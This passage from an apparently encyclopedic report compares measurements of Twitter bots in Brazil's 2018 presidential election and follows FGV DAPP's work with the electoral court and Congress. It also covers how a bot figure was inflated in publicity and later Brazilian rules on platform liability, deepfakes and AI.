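The evidence of coordination is stronger. One pair of groups shared 58 members, one user belonged to 21 groups, and the same four administrators ran 17 other groups that supported one candidate. These connections made it easy to pass a message quickly from group to group, with or without software.

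ITS Rio warned against using the sample to compare candidates, because it depended on which groups had published their links. The sample could not include private groups of family and friends. ITS Rio also said that the TSE's rules and action by the platforms might have reduced bots and false news on other networks. If campaigns moved to WhatsApp as a result, a low percentage of bots on Twitter would be a poor guide to the campaign as a whole.

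### Other measurements of the same election

Several other teams measured automation on Twitter during the 2018 campaign. Congresso em Foco's Trending Botics published the most figures. In its first week of data, from 19 September, it found 38,789 probable bots that had posted 406,742 tweets about the candidates. Of these tweets, 68 percent mentioned Bolsonaro, but that count included hostile posts as well as favourable ones, and Bolsonaro was also the candidate people discussed most.

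Its percentages for individual hashtags varied widely:

| Hashtag | Date | Share of posts from probable bots |
|---|---|---|
| #SomosBolsonaro17 (for Bolsonaro) | 29–30 September | About 17% |
| #EleNão, "not him" (against Bolsonaro) | 29–30 September | About 5% |
| #MarketeirosDoJair (for Bolsonaro) | Mid-October | 24% |
| #Caixa2doBolsonaro (against Bolsonaro) | Mid-October | 7.5% |

The October hashtags followed a report in the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* that businesses were paying for mass WhatsApp messages against the PT. Bolsonaro's supporters used #MarketeirosDoJair to insist that his online support was spontaneous, but Congresso em Foco attributed nearly a quarter of the tweets to probable bots. In both pairs, the pro-Bolsonaro hashtag had the higher share. This is reasonable evidence of more automation on that side, but campaigns often use bots specifically to push hashtags, so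 these shares are probably higher than in ordinary discussion.

The overall share was much lower. Congresso em Foco (2019) reported that Trending Botics had analysed more than 132 million tweets and attributed 4.5 million of them, about 3.4 percent, to bots. The project's figures therefore ranged from 3.4 to 24 percent depending on what it measured, even though it used a single detection tool. FGV DAPP's own results varied over a similar range.

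Machado and colleagues collected 1.43 million tweets between 19 and 28 August and, instead of trying to identify bots directly, looked for accounts that used election hashtags at least 50 times in a day. They highlighted that hashtags for Lula and Haddad had the largest share of these accounts' tweets, 47 percent, against 32 percent for Bolsonaro. But these percentages partly reflect how much people discussed each candidate. Within each candidate's own traffic, the high-frequency accounts produced 7.3 percent of tweets for Lula and Haddad, 3.7 percent for Bolsonaro and 12.6 percent for Gomes.

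This ranking conflicts with Trending Botics, and probably with Ruediger's slides. Someone who tweets 50 times a day may be a bot or a devoted volunteer, and the PT had many volunteers. The memo also found that only 1.1 percent of the links led to "junk news", its term for deceptive or highly partisan sites. This fits the Room's finding that false stories had little impact on Twitter during the August debate.

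In *Caracterização de bots no Twitter durante as Eleições Presidenciais no Brasil*, Nobre, Almeida and Ferreira of the Federal University of Minas Gerais examined the 20,000 most active Twitter accounts on each of 26 days around the two rounds, 107,887 different accounts in all. Botometer classified 1.88 percent of them as bots. Another 4.27 percent were suspended, and the researchers used a separate model to estimate that about a ninth of those were also bots.

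Surprisingly, the bots in this study posted about half as often as ordinary users in the sample, with an average of 79 tweets against 156. FGV DAPP's speed rule may well have identified different accounts. The results can look similar even so:

| Project | What counted as automated | What the percentage is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Democracy Room, 9 August debate | Accounts that FGV DAPP flagged as bots | Interactions | About 3% |
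| Trending Botics | Probable bots according to Botometer | Tweets | About 3.4% |
| Oxford memo | Accounts with 50 or more election tweets a day | Tweets with candidate or election hashtags | About 5.3% |
| Minas Gerais study | Botometer score above 0.5 | Very active accounts | 1.9% |

These four numbers measure different quantities, so averaging them would be a mistake. They make it unlikely that bots produced a fifth of the whole Twitter discussion, unless all of these methods missed most of the bots. It is much more plausible that bots produced a fifth of the discussion within a particular camp or hashtag.

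The problem seems to have grown after 2018. Pacheco (2023), in *Bots, Elections, and Controversies*, analysed 437 million tweets from 13 million accounts over two presidential election cycles. Bot engagement rose almost continuously and surged during the COVID-19 pandemic.

None of these studies measured an effect on votes. Nobre and colleagues concluded that bots had influenced the discussion, because ordinary users retweeted each bot about nine times on average and some bots held central positions in the network. That is evidence of modest influence on Twitter. In a 2018 report, Ruediger and colleagues called online misinformation strategies "as influential as ever", a stronger claim than bot percentages can support. ITS Rio was more careful and declined to say whether automation had decided any campaign's success. To estimate that, researchers would need to know which voters saw the messages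 and how they would have voted without them.

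## Work with the electoral court, Congress and the press

On 7 December 2017, before the Digital Democracy Room opened, Gilmar Mendes, then president of the electoral court (TSE), created an Advisory Council on Internet and Elections and appointed Ruediger as one of its ten unpaid members. The council was to study how the internet influences elections, especially through fake news and bots; give opinions on matters the court's president referred to it; and propose improvements to the rules. It had no power to decide cases or order anyone to remove a post.

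At least seven of the ten members worked for the state. Three were court officials, two came from government ministries, one was an army general from the cyber defence centre, and one was deputy director of the Brazilian Intelligence Agency. The others were Ruediger, Thiago Tavares of the internet safety organisation SaferNet, and Maximiliano Martinhão of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which advises on how the country runs its internet.

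Martinhão's seat caused a dispute within a week or so. According to CGI.br's minutes, *Ata Reuniao 15 12 2017* (2017), committee member Flávia Lefèvre questioned announcements that CGI.br was part of the court's group. Her objection was reasonable, because Mendes's ordinance described Martinhão as a member of CGI.br, not as its representative.

The court approved the main rules for the 2018 campaign on 18 December, eleven days after creating the council, so the council had little time to influence them. The draft rules covered the removal of online content, labels for paid posts, messaging apps and campaign spending, according to Rápido no Ar, a regional news site. The court had also taken proposals at public hearings.

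The TSE updated the council's membership in June 2018, but the council seems to have done little during the campaign. The Brazilian Report (2018), an English-language news outlet, reported that the court's committee on online campaigning did not meet once during the first-round campaign. The outlet didn't name the committee, but the description fits the advisory council. The council worked through the office of the court's president, and the court had three presidents that year, which may help explain the council's inactivity.

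On the weekend of the first round, the fact-checking agency Aos Fatos debunked 12 rumours with a combined 1.17 million shares on Facebook. Rumours about voting machines accounted for at least 844,300 of those shares.

The best-documented use of FGV DAPP's work at the court is its publication in the electoral courts' digital library. FGV DAPP authorised the library to publish its 2017 bot study in April 2018 and a second volume in June 2019. This made the research easy for judges and their staff to find, but it is not evidence that the court acted on a finding, for example by ordering Twitter to suspend a botnet.

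### The March 2018 recommendations

FGV DAPP ended its March 2018 paper with three recommendations. One was that campaigns should continuously report their spending to the court and the public, particularly spending on digital services. The department's own investigation supported this recommendation. Its researchers traced the Neves campaign's payments to a contractor more than three years after the election, but with continuous disclosure they could have done so before people voted.

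However, disclosure only covers money that campaigns declare, so better campaign accounts would probably not have revealed the business-funded WhatsApp messages that *Folha de S.Paulo* reported in October 2018.

FGV DAPP also proposed a public platform for registering and reporting bots, and tools to let citizens and officials audit online campaigning. Deciding which reports to believe would be difficult, because partisans could report their opponents in large numbers and even detailed investigations can be inconclusive. DFRLab investigated a single account in detail and still qualified its conclusion with "probably".

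The third recommendation was to give the state the technical capacity to detect bots and foreign interference early enough to stop them. This would have addressed a weakness at the court, but it would also have made mistakes more serious. A court that relied on a wrong flag could silence a voter, whereas the same error in a research paper slightly distorts a percentage. FGV DAPP's rules were not ready for that use because their error rate was unknown.

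### What the law already forbade

Much of what worried the department was already illegal. Brazil's elections law, as Congress amended it in 2017, prohibited publishing electoral content through accounts intended to disguise the user's identity. It also prohibited using digital tools that the platform did not provide, even free ones, to change the reach of electoral propaganda. Since 2013 it had been a crime to hire groups of people to attack a candidate's honour online.

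A campaign that secretly ran a botnet in 2018 would probably have broken the law even if every post was true. Proving it would have been harder, because FGV DAPP's rules could flag an account, but a court would need to know who controlled it and who had paid.

In *Bots and Brazil's electoral legal system*, the January 2019 policy paper, Ruediger and colleagues explained why it matters how false information spreads. Some people vote for a candidate's proposals and record, others for personal qualities such as charisma and honesty. False information can mislead both groups, and it reinforces the biases voters already have. False claims are not new in politics, but they argued that the difference now was the scale of online circulation, with bots generating enough shares to push a story into the mainstream.

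This is a useful argument for regulating distribution, since a judge can stop a botnet without ruling on whether its posts are true. But it probably gives bots too much weight. No rule against bots would have affected Bolsonaro's own popular post about Twitter's supposed removals, for example.

### Testimony to Congress

On 27 November 2019 Ruediger testified to a joint congressional inquiry into fake news. Two PT deputies had requested the hearing. FGV attributed the invitation to the department's work on bots, but Ruediger told the inquiry that the opinions were personal and not the foundation's. According to the official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2019), Ruediger also stressed that several political camps used bots and declined to single out a candidate.

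The slides, Ruediger's *Desinformação & Democracia*, ended with four proposals:

- **Transparency of public campaign funding.** Ruediger expected public money to pay for most of the 2020 municipal campaigns, including promoted posts. The slides suggested using a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, to follow the money. Ruediger wanted to trace it all the way to the published message.
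- **Platform liability.** Ruediger called this "absolutely central". People can identify and sue a newspaper's editor, but a false story on a platform does its damage before a complaint gets anywhere.
- **Analysis of algorithms.** Several research centres would put the same queries to a platform and compare the results, without needing access to its code. Ruediger accepted that a strange result would be a reason to look more closely, not proof of wrongdoing.
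- **Data protection.** Ruediger urged the government to appoint the authority that would enforce Brazil's data protection law, and wanted the law itself to go further.

Only the proposal on campaign money closely matched the March 2018 recommendations. The new proposals dropped the bot register and put much more emphasis on the platforms. The change was sensible because the companies held information that outside researchers lacked.

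The other witness, Miguel Freitas, an engineer at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, raised the main objection to platform liability. Freitas thought it "quite complicated" to hold a company responsible for the content people send, especially on WhatsApp, which presents itself as a tool for private communication and cannot read encrypted messages. He preferred to make companies meet their existing legal duties, such as obeying court orders to hand over records or take down a page.

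Freitas gave the example of WhatsApp, which stores an encrypted copy of each uploaded photo or video at a web address that forwarded copies keep. With a court order, investigators could ask the company which user had uploaded the file, without reading anyone's messages. This doesn't work for plain text, and it depends on WhatsApp keeping the records. Freitas said the company had told *Folha* that it did not keep them, while Deputy Natália Bonavides said it had told the inquiry that it kept information for six months. In either case, the records from 2018 were probably gone.

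Ruediger had spoken before Freitas raised the objection, so there was no direct reply. But Senator Humberto Costa had asked both witnesses whether regulating fake news might restrict freedom of expression. Ruediger, citing the philosophers Karl Popper and John Rawls, answered that people must be free to give their opinions, but that a democracy need not tolerate speech that destroys the basis of free expression. Ruediger added that platforms could protect users' privacy while curbing harmful practices.

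This is a fair reply to the claim that any regulation is censorship, but it doesn't settle who should decide which speech is that dangerous. A company facing lawsuits has good reason to remove lawful posts as well. Freitas's narrower approach avoids much of this problem because a judge decides, but it is slower.

Ruediger told the inquiry that online campaigns happen in real time, while the procedures for questioning and punishing abuses are "analogue". His complaint about speed was well founded. Haddad's coalition took a case to the TSE over mass WhatsApp messaging in the 2018 campaign. The court dismissed it in 2021, and rejected the coalition's request to clarify the ruling in a session that ended on 8 June 2026.

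At the hearing, Ruediger was also more cautious about foreign interference than the department had been in 2018. He said there had been some, but not enough to change a result or seriously distort the debate, and that Brazilians were mainly responsible. This fits the small number of posts FGV DAPP had found from the two suspected foreign networks.

Ruediger was less forthcoming about the method. He mentioned posts less than a second apart and called the method "robust and conservative". Lídice da Mata, who was writing the inquiry's report, later asked how the department classified a Twitter user as a bot and whether it could share a list of those it had identified. Ruediger offered to send the methodology and cooperate on the data, but gave no error rate.

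### How one figure grew

The Room's free daily analyses were easy for journalists to use, and JOTA, Congresso em Foco and the Atlantic Council gave the department's work a wider audience.

The Atlantic Council presented the August debate analysis fairly carefully. Its website summary, which DFRLab also carried in its election series, opened with the low figure of 3 percent for bots. The summary lost some detail by calling the República de Curitiba article "unverifiable", although Lupa had labelled it false.

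The Atlantic Council's researchers later put less emphasis on bots in Brazil. *Disinformation in Democracies* (Bandeira et al., 2019) concluded that real people spread most of the disinformation there, and that polarisation and distrust of institutions drove it. Automation was more prominent in Mexico.

A less careful version came from publicity for the bot monitor Trending Botics, which cited FGV DAPP to show how serious the problem was. LBBOnline, an advertising trade site, published two versions of the publicity, and both went well beyond the original finding:

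| Source | Figure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ruediger and colleagues, August 2017 | Almost 20% | Twitter interactions among Neves's supporters in the 2014 second round |
| FGV DAPP, March 2018 | Up to 20% | Interactions at key moments, such as the second-round debate |
| LBBOnline, launch publicity | Nearly 20% | "All political discussions on social networks" |
| LBBOnline, later publicity | About 20% | Discussions about politics on social networks in Brazil |

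After FGV DAPP had left out Neves's supporters, the publicity presented nearly the same number as a general rate instead of a peak. It also applied the Twitter figure to social networks as a whole, including Facebook and WhatsApp, which the bot study had not measured. The later version also described bots as "instigating" the discussions, but a bot can retweet a message without having started the discussion.

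The Wilson Center summarised the same study accurately, giving the overall figure and specifying that it referred to Twitter. Trending Botics' overall result was about 3.4 percent, roughly a sixth of the figure in its publicity.

Politicians could also easily confuse which platform the evidence was about. When Ruediger showed the inquiry how one bot's message had spread, Senator Kátia Abreu asked whether bots worked on prepaid phones. Ruediger explained that the slide was about Twitter, not WhatsApp.

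### What became of the proposals

Platform liability has advanced the furthest. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that platforms are presumed liable for illegal content spread through paid promotion or artificial distribution networks, including those run by bots. A platform can avoid liability by showing it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. The ruling is close to what Ruediger wanted, although it left elections to separate rules. Data protection also advanced when the national authority began work in 2020.

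The TSE has gradually tightened those election rules. Derechos Digitales (2023), a Latin American digital rights organisation, highlights resolutions on electoral propaganda from 2019 and 2021 in its review of the changes between the two presidential campaigns. In February 2024 the court banned deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) from electoral propaganda. It also required campaigns to label other AI-generated content, banned them from using bots to simulate a conversation with a candidate, and made platforms liable if they failed to remove certain serious content immediately.

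The court has since also made rules for AI chatbots. Courthouse News quoted one critic, Archegas, who thought compliance might require structural changes to AI systems because companies could not easily build a separate version of a model for the election period. Archegas considered many of the rules important but doubted Brazil could make foreign platforms follow them. Another commentator, Barcellos, thought the electoral courts' enforcement was relatively effective.

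Ruediger complained in 2019 that WhatsApp had no office in Brazil during the 2018 election, so the court had to speak to the company by teleconference. In August 2024 the Supreme Court blocked X, formerly Twitter, after it closed its Brazilian office and failed to appoint a legal representative. X complied and returned in October. Brazil can force a large platform to obey, but in this case the country went more than a month without the service during a municipal election campaign.

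Researchers' access to social media data has worsened. In 2019 Ruediger praised Twitter as one of the most open networks and criticised Facebook for closing itself off. According to ESMPU, he also sat on the Latin American advisory committee of Social Science One, an initiative created with Facebook to study social media and elections. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in August 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow public posts. Repeating the Room's 2018 work on Twitter would now be much more expensive.

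FGV DAPP had already broadened its monitoring by then. Ruediger and Grassi (2020), in *The digital ecosystem in the 2020 municipal elections in Brazil*, studied 1,426,687 posts from Facebook, YouTube and Twitter in November 2020. They focused on the narratives behind distrust of the electoral system rather than on which accounts were automated. This suited the problem better because the department had found no significant use of bots in the 2018 discussion of printed votes.

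On 4 August 2026, two months before the October elections, the TSE rewrote the 2017 ordinance and revived the advisory council as the Advisory Council on Informational Integrity and the 2026 Elections. Its tasks include following disinformation, the misuse of AI and the coordinated spread of false information. The new ordinance doesn't mention bots by name, and it no longer reserves seats for the army or the intelligence agency. It provides for experts in fields such as AI, organised crime, the press and public health, and for one representative of academia.

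The court left the appointments for later, so the ordinance does not establish whether Ruediger would return. This time the court set a timetable, with meetings preferably once a month from August until the council's mandate ends on 31 December 2026.
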